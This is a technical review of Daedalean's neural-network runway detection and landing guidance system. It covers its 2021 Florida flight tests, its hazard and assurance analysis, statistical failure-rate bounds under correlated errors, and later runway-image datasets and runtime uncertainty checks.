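|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 23 m | 25 | 4 |
| Sebastian 23 | 23 m | 2 | 7 |
| Vero Beach 12L | 23 m | 0 | 4 |
| Vero Beach 12R | 32 m | 0 | 3 |
| Melbourne 9L | 46 m | 4 | 2 |

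The first flight left Melbourne, Florida, at 12:37 in clear weather with scattered clouds. The pilot made four approaches to Sebastian 10 and four to Vero Beach 12L, deliberately weaving on some of them, and returned to Melbourne on a steep eight-degree descent. The second flight left at 18:06, before sunset. The sun was in the camera's view on the first few approaches and caused severe glare. The pilot made three approaches to Vero Beach 12R, then seven to Sebastian 23, and returned to Melbourne in very low light.

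### Eighteen approaches or twenty

Balduzzi and colleagues count 18 approaches in their summary, but their appendix has charts of 20 because it includes the two final landings at Melbourne.

The main text and the appendix also disagree about the results of each flight. Counting the final landings, the main text describes nine approaches on the first flight and eleven on the second, while the appendix reverses these numbers. The appendix probably has the two flights swapped. In the main text, the system loses the runway on approaches 2 and 4 of the first flight and has trouble with parallel runways on approaches 6 and 8. The appendix reports much the same sequence of problems on approaches 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the second flight. Its runway names don't settle the matter, because it labels all nine approaches of its second flight as Vero Beach 12R, which fits neither version.

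The two accounts also differ on how many approaches had each kind of problem.

| Problem | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Runway lost during hard turns | 2 | 3 |
| No guidance with several runways in view | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong guidance from a track outside the runway | 0 | 2 |
| Distance and height shifted by a wrong database entry | 1 | 2 |
| Runway not detected in low light | 1 | 0 |

According to the appendix, 8 of the 20 approaches had a problem. Many of the problems were brief or harmless, and on some of those approaches the pilot was deliberately trying to make the system fail. Still, the summary's conclusion that "the system performed well" is generous.

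### Accuracy against GPS

The first approach, a four-degree descent to runway 10 at Sebastian, went as planned. Guidance started 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way.

Even a small angular error can matter near the runway, because Daedalean measures the angles from points well beyond the threshold, 1,000 metres for the vertical angle and 2,000 metres for the sideways one. At 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, 0.3 degrees corresponds to about 8 metres of height or 13 metres sideways, and the edge of a 23-metre runway is only 11.5 metres from its centreline. A pilot who can see the runway would easily correct such an error, but an autopilot with no other source of guidance might miss the runway.

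The real error could be smaller or larger, because GPS was the only reference. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the GPS position was uncertain by 10 metres, which at the same point is nearly 0.4 degrees vertically. GPS error alone could therefore account for a disagreement of 0.3 degrees, and a camera error of similar size could go unnoticed even where the two agree closely. They also corrected the GPS height afterwards, using the altitude measured at touchdown. The comparison is good enough to rule out gross errors on this approach, but not to show how precise the system is near the ground.

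### Hard turns

On two approaches of the first flight, the pilot made random, sharp turns to stress the system. The system lost track of the runway and found it again after a few seconds. The appendix shows the filter extrapolating the aircraft's position during one of these gaps.

Balduzzi and colleagues attribute these losses of the runway to the slow computer, which could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, or on about one image in eight. Between detections, the software used the camera's rotation to estimate where the runway had moved in the image. At 70 knots and 30 degrees of bank, an aircraft turns through almost 13 degrees in 1.4 seconds, so a small error in that estimate could easily put the runway outside the expected area. The explanation is convincing, and faster hardware should help a good deal, but no flight in the project tested the prediction that it would make such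 losses "highly unlikely".

Daedalean's publicity was more favourable. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021), a company text about a video of eight of the landings, describes sharp roll manoeuvres meant to make the visual landing system (VLS) lose the runway and concludes, "VLS won." That may be true of the landings in the video, but not of all the approaches flown that day.

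### Parallel runways and a river

Vero Beach runways 12L and 12R lie side by side, and 12R is twice as long. On two of the four approaches to 12L, the system detected several runways, and 12R came into view first. According to the main text, the system never established a track on 12L, estimated its own uncertainty as very high, and gave no guidance. Giving no guidance is about the best way for the system to fail when the pilot is looking outside.

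The appendix records a track "outside the runway" on one approach, which led to wrong guidance, and a similar failure two approaches later. If the appendix has swapped the flights, these are the same two approaches to 12L, and the appendix and the main text disagree on whether the pilot saw wrong guidance or none. If it hasn't, they are two further failures that the main text omits. Either way, the most serious failures of the day appear only in the appendix's captions. The system's hazard analysis rates unannounced wrong guidance as more severe than a loss of guidance because the pilot may follow it.

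Balduzzi and colleagues write that the newer version, with out-of-distribution detection, easily detects the situation and withholds its guidance. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than catching new failures in flight, because the developers already knew about these. Where runways are parallel, they propose that the pilot confirm the target on the display. An aircraft without a pilot would have to get the choice of runway from its flight plan and identify the correct one itself.

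Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The banks looked like the sides of a runway and the bridges like its two ends. The tracker does little to prevent such an error, because a river stays in place and the false detection is therefore consistent from one image to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections on the test flights mostly to a lack of training data and to a threshold chosen to avoid missing real runways.

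The software would reject a river that is nowhere near a runway in its database, but a river beside an airport could still be mistaken for a runway. Matching by coordinates also requires the aircraft's position, and during these flights the software used GPS to help with the initial selection.

### A wrong width in the database

On the first approach to Vero Beach 12R, the system slightly underestimated its distance from the runway and its height above it. The error came from a slightly incorrect runway width in the database, not from the neural networks. Computed distance and height are both proportional to that width, so if the listed width is 10% too small, an aircraft at 200 feet appears to be at 180 feet.

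The descent angle still stayed within 0.3 degrees of GPS, because an equal percentage error in height and distance leaves their ratio unchanged. A pilot following the angle would hardly notice the error, but anything that relies on absolute height, such as a rule to climb away at 200 feet if the runway isn't visible, would be off by the full percentage. The error was in the safer direction this time, whereas a width listed as too large would have made the aircraft seem higher than it was.

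Comparing the whole system with an outside reference uncovered this fault, and even a GPS reference was good enough for that. No amount of testing the networks on labelled images would have uncovered it.

### Dusk

On the seven approaches to runway 23 at Sebastian, the system found the runway later and later as the light faded. Guidance started at about 1.4 nautical miles on the first approach and, according to the main text, always before the aircraft came within 1 nautical mile. At 70 knots, guidance that starts at 1 nautical mile lasts 36 seconds before the evaluated stretch ends, compared with 87 seconds if it starts at 2 nautical miles. On the last of these approaches, the runway was barely visible in the camera image, but the guidance was useful. On the final landing at Melbourne, the detector did not find the runway.

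The only observation from the FAA in the results is its pilots' remark that the system had failed to detect the runway in the evening although they could see it themselves. Part of the reason for the failure was the camera, which had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the scene looked to a person.

The final landing was well outside the system's operating conditions, and Daedalean had never promised that it would work there. The system found nothing. Its out-of-distribution detection was off, so it could not check whether the light was good enough and shut itself down if it wasn't. For a pilot that evening, the result was the same as if it had shut down. In other poor light, a detector without such a check might find the wrong thing.

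### New runways and the GPS backup

The seven approaches to runways that the second network had not seen are the most useful for predicting performance elsewhere. According to the main text, five of them went well. Daedalean's founder, Luuk van Dijk, said in a press release carried by AVweb that the system spotted an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 km away. However, seeing a runway at that distance is easier than measuring its geometry, and the evaluated guidance begins at 2 nautical miles (3.7 km).

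All seven were at Vero Beach, so they are closer to one new airport than to seven new runways. The setting was also not entirely new, because Daedalean had already made three two-hour flights in the area, with more than 40 approaches, to collect training images. The training data therefore included the flat coastal landscape and the Florida light. A mountain airfield in winter would have been a harder test of generalization, but the tests were limited to a single day in March.

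The flights also only partly tested whether the system could serve as a backup for GPS. Once it had locked on to a runway, it computed its guidance from the camera and the database alone, as a backup must. But the software had used GPS to help select the runway, Daedalean recorded GPS throughout as its reference, and nobody tried a complete approach without GPS.

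## From errors on single images to a system failure rate

Twenty approaches in one day are far too few to measure how often the landing system gives wrong guidance, so Balduzzi and colleagues also work through a safety assessment on paper. It traces the networks' errors on single images through the geometry, the filter and the tracker to the guidance that the pilot receives. It mostly concerns the second network, which measures the runway's geometry. They describe the exercise as less than a full certification because its scope is limited and some material is confidential.

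### The hazards of landing guidance

The assessment lists ten failure conditions for pilot advisory use and eight for full autonomy, which Balduzzi and colleagues include only as an example.

| Failure | Pilot advisory | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection lost, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Runway detection lost, unannounced | Minor | Minor |
| Another object detected as a runway | Minor | Not listed |
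| Runway in view but not detected | Minor | Not listed |
| Guidance lost, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, unannounced | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, unannounced | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring gives false alarms | Minor | Minor |

With a pilot on board, eight of the ten conditions are minor because the system is only for daylight and good visibility, when a pilot who loses it can see the runway and land by eye. Even an unannounced loss is minor, because a pilot on approach knows there is a runway ahead and will notice if the expected guidance is missing. A pilot may not notice a loss of traffic detection, since an empty traffic display can look normal.

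The two failure conditions rated major are the ones a pilot may not notice. Wrong guidance can look right, and once monitoring has failed, nothing warns the pilot of other faults. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the crew to notice "erratic behaviour" by looking outside, but guidance can be wrong without being erratic. In the test flights, the wrong runway width shifted the computed height and distance smoothly. Balduzzi and colleagues also justify the major rating by a "large reduction of safety margins", which is closer to the FAA's description of a hazardous failure than of a major one.

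Without a pilot, unannounced wrong guidance is rated catastrophic because it could steer the aircraft into the ground. A loss of guidance that the system announces is still rated minor, on the assumption that "an alternate landing method exists". But in the system's operating concept the airport has no ILS, so the alternative would probably be satellite guidance or a diversion. If the aircraft is using the camera because GPS has failed, satellite guidance is unavailable, and the minor rating may be too low.

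Balduzzi and colleagues assign runway detection to assurance level D in both the advisory and autonomous versions of the system. They assign guidance and monitoring to level C when the system advises a pilot and to level A when it operates without one. Only the advisory version would therefore stay within EASA's initial limit for learned components.

Level D looks too low for detection, because detection failures can contribute to a condition graded major. Balduzzi and colleagues draw a fault tree for that condition, unannounced wrong guidance, and list among the possible causes locking on to the wrong runway or to an object that isn't a runway. In an autonomous aircraft, the same errors could presumably contribute to a catastrophic condition.

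The fault trees contain no probabilities. Balduzzi and colleagues name the quantities that need target values, such as false detections per flight hour, but publish no values for them. The obvious benchmark for the advisory version is the FAA's general target for a major failure on the lightest aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.

### Learning assurance alongside DO-178C

Balduzzi and colleagues go through the ten groups of objectives in DO-178C and list what else developers would have to produce for a neural network.

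| DO-178C activity | Additions for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Planning | Plan for the learning aspects of certification; plan and standards for data; standards for network design |
| Development | Data requirements; training and validation sets; design document for the network and its training; the weights |
| Verifying high-level requirements | None |
| Verifying the design | Reviews of the network design and data; analysis of how well the data cover the requirements |
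| Verifying code and integration | Analysis of the network's performance |
| Testing | Test set; test results before and after the move to the flight computer |
| Checking the verification | Review of the test set and of how well it covers the operating conditions |
| Configuration management, quality assurance, liaison with the regulator | None |

The program that runs the network remains ordinary software. One sample requirement is that it process each image within 5 milliseconds. Other requirements specify the images, for example a brightness between 30 and 140 and a contrast between 25 and 95. Developers would meet these by choosing suitable data in the W-shaped process.

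The mapping pairs performance analysis with source code review, and coverage of the operating conditions with structural coverage. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but it doesn't make the new evidence as strong as the traditional evidence.

The project also left out the test set. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the system was still being designed and that a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. They used the validation images instead, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on a fresh test set.

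### The images and their coverage

Trained staff marked the runway in more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports, which took about 20 seconds per image, or more than 1,100 hours in total. Daedalean added over 30,000 computer-generated images and used about 85% of the combined set for training. Random cropping, rotation, mirroring and brightness changes turned these into about 100 million training examples, but added no new runways.

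Balduzzi and colleagues measure coverage by dividing the possible positions of the aircraft into 1,000 boxes, with ten ranges for each of three quantities. About 700 of the boxes contain images. The empty ones are mostly dangerous places to fly, such as positions that are both very high and far to one side.

The 70% coverage figure overstates how complete the data are, because one image is enough to count a box as covered and the boxes account only for position, not for other operating conditions. Adding the aircraft's three angles, with ten ranges each, would give a million boxes, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them. Balduzzi and colleagues also found too few images of bad weather and none of deserts or of runways wider than 50 metres, and they conclude that the data are not complete enough.

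### Errors on familiar and new runways

The computed height depends on the angle between the two sides of the runway in the image, so the error in this angle is a good example of the network's accuracy. The table gives this error for several validation sets. The last column shows how often the error was smaller than the network's estimated standard deviation, which should be about 68% of the time if the estimates are correct.

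| Validation images | Median error | 95% of errors below | Within reported deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from training approaches | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| New approaches at Buochs | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% |
| New approaches at Brno | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
| Runways absent from training | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

On new runways, the typical error is about four times as large as on random images from the training approaches, and the network's reported uncertainty is far too small. The filter gives most weight to estimates with low reported uncertainty, so it gives these inaccurate estimates too much weight. The figures come from partway through training, so a finished network may do better. But Balduzzi and colleagues conclude in their later analysis of the errors that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways and needed further development to work on others.

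On approaches at three airports, blurring the runway in the image nearly always increased the network's error much more than blurring the background. This is good evidence that the network relies mainly on the runway. However, the training data included images from all three airports, so the test can't explain what goes wrong at a new airport.

### Checking the reported uncertainty

Balduzzi and colleagues check the four networks' combined uncertainty estimate by dividing each error by the estimated standard deviation. If the estimate is right, the results should follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

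On the validation images, the curves have roughly the right shape. Their means range from −0.11 to 0.28 and their standard deviations from 0.51 to 0.73, so on average the four networks together overstate their uncertainty. This error is on the cautious side, but Balduzzi and colleagues had expected the networks to understate it, because networks with the same design and training should agree too readily. The researchers suspect that the networks may be unstable.

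These averages leave out one runway, which Balduzzi and colleagues removed because its errors were clearly biased and would have shifted the glide slope in their later simulations. They say the likely cause is a lack of training data. An aircraft landing on a similar runway in service would get the same kind of biased errors, so removing the runway makes the rest of the analysis too optimistic.

The normal distribution also fits worst at the extremes, which matter most for safety. In a normal distribution, fewer than one error in a million exceeds five standard deviations. A distribution with a similar middle and heavier tails could make such errors a thousand times more common, and the means and standard deviations would barely show it.

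### A bound from a million hypothetical images

Next, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how far the average error in service could differ from the measured one. If the scaled errors are independent and normally distributed, the margin is

ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n,

where σ is their standard deviation, n is the number of test images and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is false. The function erf⁻¹ converts that chance into a number of standard deviations. They assume that σ is below 5, a cautious limit, and choose δ so that the chance of any of their twelve bounds being false is one in ten million. With n = 1,000,000, this gives

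ε ≈ 5.76 × 5 / 1,000 ≈ 0.029.

The mean scaled error in the horizontal position of the vanishing point was 0.284, so in service it should lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

Balduzzi and colleagues did not collect the million images. They assume "optimistically" that a test set of that size would give the same results as the validation images, and they estimate that it would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view to collect and about six weeks of work for 20 people to label. The six validation sets contained only about 12,000 images in total, for which the same formula gives a margin of 0.26, almost as large as the biggest mean error.

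Even with a million images, the result would limit the error only relative to the uncertainty that the networks output, not in pixels or metres. An error of 50 metres passes if the reported standard deviation is 100 metres, so the system also needs a rule to withhold guidance when the uncertainty is too large.

### Rejecting images without a runway

The bound applies only to images that contain a runway. The first network sometimes reports a runway where there is none, so a check rejects any image whose reported uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this check on false detections collected in flight.

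They report a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.964 at the chosen threshold, and describe these figures as measuring how well the check flags unfamiliar images. But recall rises as they raise the threshold and the check rejects fewer images, which makes sense only if the figures describe the images it accepts. On that reading, the check accepted 96.4% of real runways, and 1.4% of the images it accepted had no runway.

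The second figure depends on the ratio of runways to false detections in the test, which Balduzzi and colleagues do not give. About 1.4% of the false detections passed the check if the numbers were equal, and almost 7% if there were five times as many runways. Balduzzi and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same images. False detections are only one kind of unfamiliar image, and fog or a damaged lens would need separate tests.

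The real runways that the check rejected were hard to see, very far away or very close. Rejecting distant runways is fairly harmless because it only delays the start of guidance. Rejecting close ones can interrupt guidance shortly before landing.

### From an angle to a height

Small errors in the network's six measurements can grow when conventional code converts them into a position. For a level camera at height h above the extended centreline of a runway of width W, a small error Δθ, in radians, in the angle between the runway's sides changes the computed height by about

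Δh ≈ (h²/W + W/4) · Δθ.

The error in the computed height therefore grows roughly with the square of the height. For a runway 30 metres wide, an error of one degree changes the computed height by about 6 metres at a height of 100 metres, but by more than 20 metres at 200 metres. An aircraft on a three-degree descent is at 200 metres about two nautical miles out, near where the guidance starts.

The median error on new runways was 1.7 degrees. At a true height of 200 metres, this would give a computed height of about 167 or 250 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in the full geometry. Altitude is sensitive to this angle when the aircraft is far away and high, and distance is sensitive to it when the aircraft is well off to one side. When the aircraft is aligned with the runway and within a kilometre of it, where the pilot has least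 time to correct a mistake, height, distance and glide slope are "very robust" to errors in all six measurements.

### How long errors last

A filter can remove an error that lasts for one image, but it can do much less about one that lasts for several seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft on approach covers 1.7 nautical miles at 70 knots. This takes 87 seconds, during which a camera taking six images a second records about 525. Suppose also that the network gets 1% of these images badly wrong, and that the guidance becomes dangerous after ten bad images in a row.

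If the errors are independent, the chance of ten bad images in a row from any given starting point is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. It almost never happens. If each error lasts two seconds instead, it affects 12 images, and the approach contains only about 525 / 12 ≈ 44 independent draws. The chance of at least one bad stretch is then

1 − 0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 0.36.

So more than a third of approaches would include dangerous guidance, although the network is still wrong on only 1% of images.

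Suppose dangerous guidance may occur on no more than one approach in 10,000. By the same calculation, a network with independent errors would meet this target even if it was wrong on one image in five. If each error lasted two seconds, the network could be wrong on only about two images in a million.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the errors in their network last. They used the integrated autocorrelation time,

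τ = 1 + 2 Σ ρ(t),

where ρ(t) is the correlation between errors that are t images apart. It is roughly the time that must pass before two errors count as unrelated. Averaged over the real training approaches, it was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the five quantities they report. On a single approach at Buochs, it ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds. These figures describe errors of all sizes, most of them small, so they do not establish how long a dangerous error would last. But they make two seconds a reasonable assumption.

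Errors that persist across consecutive images also weaken the bound from a million images. If errors last three seconds, every 18 images count as one, so a million images provide only as much evidence as about 56,000 independent ones. The margin then grows from 0.029 to 0.12. The real margin would probably be even wider, because separate approaches to the same runway also resemble one another.

### What the filter removes

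The system's Kalman filter assumes that errors in successive images are unrelated, which the measurements contradict.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the filter in simulation, without images. They generated flight paths, calculated the correct measurements at each moment, added random errors from the distribution described above and passed the results to the filter. This takes little computation, so a developer could simulate millions of approaches. They presented two approaches, a straight descent of three degrees and a curved one that strays about 200 metres to the side, and simulated each 20 times.

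Without a filter, the output was very noisy, especially on the curved path. A moving average over two seconds reduced the noise but left some large errors in height, distance and glide slope on that path. The Kalman filter left no large errors on either path. With no large errors in twenty runs, the rate could still be as high as 14% of similar approaches, at 95% confidence.

A bigger problem is that the simulated errors were independent from one image to the next. Averaging 12 images reduces independent errors to 29% of their original size. If errors last three seconds and their correlation fades steadily, averaging the same 12 images reduces them only to about 82%. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, like the one on the excluded runway. The Kalman filter does more than take an average, but without other sensors it has little information for detecting a smooth, lasting error. The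 simulations therefore show that the filter works well on independent errors, the kind it was designed for.

### Missing the runway and losing lock

Balduzzi and colleagues use similar calculations for the first network and its tracker. The tracker accepts a runway after a set number of detections in a row, k. If the network misses the runway in a proportion p of images, the average delay is

((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p images.

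For p = 0.05 and k = 5, this is 5.8 images, or just under a second. The chance of never finding a runway falls steeply the longer it stays in view.

The tracker drops a runway after a set number of consecutive misses. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate the chance of this happening during five minutes of tracking if the network misses the runway in 10% of images. The chance is 1.6% with a limit of five misses and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ with a limit of ten. This improvement depends entirely on misses being independent. If each miss instead lasted two seconds, it would exceed either limit, and the five minutes would contain 150 independent chances of a miss, so the tracker would almost certainly lose the runway at least once.

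The calculation for false detections has the same weakness. The tracker would accept random false detections only if they lined up by chance, which is extremely unlikely. But the false detections in flight were mostly of real objects, such as the river with two bridges, and so were not random. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the W-shaped process should eliminate such errors if developers follow it correctly, but they give no measurement of how well it does so.

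### The weakest link

The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the argument. It affects the bound, the filter simulations and the tracker calculations, and the measured error times contradict it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete assessment would include the correlations. Poor performance on new runways is almost as serious a weakness, and better statistics can't fix it. Daedalean would need images from many more airports or a better network.

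They do not calculate a final failure rate. The remaining step could look like this:

failures per flight hour = approaches per hour × chance of dangerous guidance per approach × chance that no warning follows.

With one approach per hour and a monitor that misses one dangerous error in ten, the target of 10⁻⁴ would allow dangerous guidance on one approach in 1,000. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 3,000 independent approaches without dangerous guidance. Showing that the system meets the target would also require evidence that the monitor catches nine dangerous errors in ten, which is hard to provide when the monitor relies on uncertainty estimates from the same four networks.

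The project therefore shows how a developer could work towards the target for an advisory system, but not that Daedalean's system meets it. Balduzzi and colleagues say that their analysis provides "all the elements for a complete safety assessment". That is fair for the steps it lists, but several of the numbers are assumptions or examples. The autonomous version would need a failure rate at least a hundred times lower, even under the FAA's targets for the lightest aircraft.

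### Later approaches to the failure rate

Durand and colleagues centre the certification argument on the probability of failure. They describe each case by a few numbers, such as the aircraft's position, and use a search algorithm to choose which cases to simulate. From the results, they fit a simpler model that predicts failures with little computation. They can then estimate the overall probability of failure by weighting each condition by how often it occurs in service.

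This uses far fewer simulations than random sampling and finds the conditions in which the network fails, which an average error can hide. It still depends on a realistic simulator and on knowing how often each condition occurs. For a network that processes single images, developers must also work out how failures on successive images are related during an approach. Durand and colleagues note that EASA considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient.

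Paul and colleagues rely more on the design of the whole system. Their hypothetical runway alignment system has three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each with its own neural network. Losing the steering and steering wrongly are both catastrophic. They accept that requirements on a network can't always prevent it from giving a wrong answer on an ordinary image it has never encountered. They therefore require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

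Waiting for ten cycles avoids alarms from brief errors. But the requirement doesn't cover two networks giving the same wrong answer, and three cameras give much less protection if their errors have a common cause. Suppose each network fails on one landing in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three networks fail together on one landing in a billion. If just 1% of the failures affect all three, they fail together on one landing in 100,000.

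Darkness is an obvious common cause of error for the network in Paul and colleagues' example, because it would affect all three cameras at the same time. The network was trained on about 179,000 simulated images of a single runway, and its average squared error was at least four times as large at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud.

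## Laboratory tests and mathematical proofs since the studies

Outsiders can't repeat the tests of Daedalean's landing system because the company published neither its networks nor its images. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) tried to address this with *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open collection of runway images. Its builders work at Airbus, the engineering firm Scalian, ONERA and the Toulouse research institute IRT Saint Exupéry.

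### Runway images from a virtual globe

Nearly all the images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery as seen from any chosen position. A person marks a runway's four corners once on the map, and software then labels every image of that runway, much as Acubed's did. The training set contains 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set contains 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways that don't appear in training, and 103 real images of 38 runways. The real images are frames from landing videos on the web, and people marked the runway corners in them by hand.

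Ducoffe and colleagues define the operating conditions as a cone in front of the runway. The aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the aiming point and within 4 degrees of the centreline, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with further limits on pitch, roll and yaw. The runway must be fully visible in clear daylight and have the usual painted stripes at its threshold. This definition may be more useful than the images, because it gives teams a shared basis for deciding which images a network should handle, even when they disagree about the network.

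In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the collection with partners that now include Thales and the French defence procurement agency. The first version covered only single-runway airports, although airports with several runways handle about 80% of commercial traffic. The new version covers 260 of the world's busiest airports and has about 110,000 images, all synthetic, from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator.

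Combining the sources took extra work because the same coordinates can fall a few metres apart in two programs, which is enough to make a runway corner label inaccurate. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to find the threshold stripes in overhead views and used it to correct the runway coordinates for each source.

The new approach cone runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold. It allows 30 degrees of roll far out, but only 10 degrees over the last 2,500 metres. For each runway and source, software picks ten random positions and attitudes in each of three distance bands, with every permitted value equally likely. Steep banks therefore appear as often as level flight, so an average score on these images does not estimate the average in service.

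### Scores on LARD 2.0

Bougacha and colleagues tested detectors from the YOLO family, which find all the objects in an image in a single pass. They trained the networks on half of the airports and tested them on the other half, so none of the test runways appeared in the training set. *LARD 2.0*, a set of conference slides by Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025), lists two other designs, DETR and FCOS, among the models supplied with the collection, but the published scores cover only YOLO.

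The main score is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Here, a detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. The score combines the proportion of reported boxes that are correct with the proportion of runways found, over all confidence thresholds.

In images of airports with several runways, the aircraft can be inside the approach cone of one runway and just outside that of the next. The researchers therefore label a runway as near the boundary if some value exceeds its normal limit but stays within twice that limit. They trained one YOLOv8 network to find only runways within the normal limits, and another to find those near the boundary as well.

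| Runways that count in the test | Trained on runways inside the conditions | Trained on near-boundary runways as well |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the conditions | 0.967 | 0.870 |
| Inside and near the boundary | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Inside, plus the most favourable choice of near-boundary runways | 0.965 | 0.969 |

The second network's score rises by almost 0.1 between the first two rows, although its output is identical. In the first row, it loses points for finding real runways that don't count. The scoring method in the last row removes most of that penalty by counting whichever near-boundary runways give the best score once the network's output is known. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a landing system can't choose afterwards which runways it should have reported.

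The score of 0.967 also doesn't show how many surplus boxes the first network produced. It drew 80,002 boxes on test images that contained 61,788 labelled runways, including those near the boundary, so at least 18,214 boxes were surplus. Some may be duplicates or runways well outside the conditions. Average precision ranks boxes by confidence, so surplus boxes at the bottom of the list barely lower the score. A landing system has to use one threshold, and its safety depends on the errors at that threshold, which the score doesn't measure. With a stricter overlap requirement of three quarters, the same network scores 0.812. Imprecise boxes matter less in a system like Daedalean's, where a second network measures the runway's geometry inside an enlarged box.

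### From one source to another, and to real images

Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven YOLOv11 networks to find out how much a detector depends on the source of its images. Five networks used one source each, five used all but one, and the last used all five sources. The network trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, probably because it had overfitted to the simulator's runway models and textures. Networks trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps did well on each other's images because both sources lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Google Earth, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite imagery, was the best single source.

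This is a reason for caution about any network trained and tested successfully in the same simulator. It also suggests an easy partial test for developers with few real images, who could keep one simulator's images out of training and test the network on them. But five synthetic sources can share defects that no real camera has. All the images show clear weather, and none includes a dirty window or sun shining into the lens.

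The original LARD dataset was designed to measure directly how much a detector's score drops from synthetic to real images. Five of its runways appear in both the synthetic training images and the real test images, so a lower score on the real images of those runways couldn't be due to an unfamiliar runway. But Ducoffe and colleagues published no detector scores. Pagetti and colleagues ran a YOLOv8 network on a cockpit video of a landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, and gave no score either.

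Even if a detector found the runway in all 103 real images, its failure rate on similar images could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Counting each of the 38 runways as one sample raises that limit to about 8%.

### Real images of traffic

Traffic detection has a much larger public collection of real images. Amazon released its Airborne Object Tracking dataset in 2021 for a competition to detect other aircraft from drones. It contains about 5.9 million greyscale images from nearly 5,000 short flight sequences, many of them planned encounters with another aircraft. The competition allowed an average of one false alarm every two hours.

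Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the collection to develop AirTrack, the detection and tracking system that AutoODD later searched for hidden failures. They report that AirTrack has a more than 95% probability of tracking an aircraft up to 700 metres away. That range may be enough for a slow drone, but two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each would close that distance in less than six seconds.

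The competition's limit of one false alarm every two hours is reasonable for research, but far too loose for an aircraft without a pilot. EASA and Daedalean classified an undetected false output on such an aircraft as catastrophic, and even the FAA's loosest target for catastrophic failures is one per million flight hours. The competition's limit is 500,000 times that rate. Most false alarms would not cause a dangerous manoeuvre, but a developer would have to prove that nearly all of them were harmless.

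### A consistency check from satellite navigation

A satellite receiver needs a minimum number of satellites to compute its position. With more than that, it can check whether the extra measurements agree, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to runway corners. The researchers did the work mainly at Stanford University, with support from Airbus's Silicon Valley centre.

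Their network receives a 224 × 224 pixel image of the runway. For each runway corner, it produces a coarse grid of scores, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the grid positions. This average can fall between grid points, so the result can be more precise than the grid. The network also estimates a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. Training penalises an error less when σ is large, but it also penalises a large σ, so the network can't avoid penalties by always giving a large σ.

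Three standard network designs had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels with this method, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels with a conventional final stage. All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop.

The check has four steps:

1. Find the aircraft pose that best fits the four corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
2. Calculate where the corners of the real runway would appear from that pose.
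3. Divide the remaining disagreement in each coordinate by its σ, square the results and add them up to get a total T.
4. Reject the image if T is too large.

Four corners provide eight coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, so two pieces of information are left over. In effect, they test whether the corners could belong to a rectangle with the right ratio of length to width. If the network's errors follow the normal distributions it predicts, the probability that a good image exceeds a limit t is

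P(T > t) = e^(−t/2).

A limit of 13.8 therefore rejects one good image in 1,000. At 30 images a second, that would still cause two or three false alarms on an 87-second approach, so a practical system would need a higher limit or would have to wait for several rejections in a row. (The published pseudocode has the final comparison the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.)

The false alarm rate is very sensitive to σ. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing each σ by about 20%. Without that correction, T is 1.44 times as large as it should be, and the limit of 13.8 rejects about eight good images in 1,000 instead of one.

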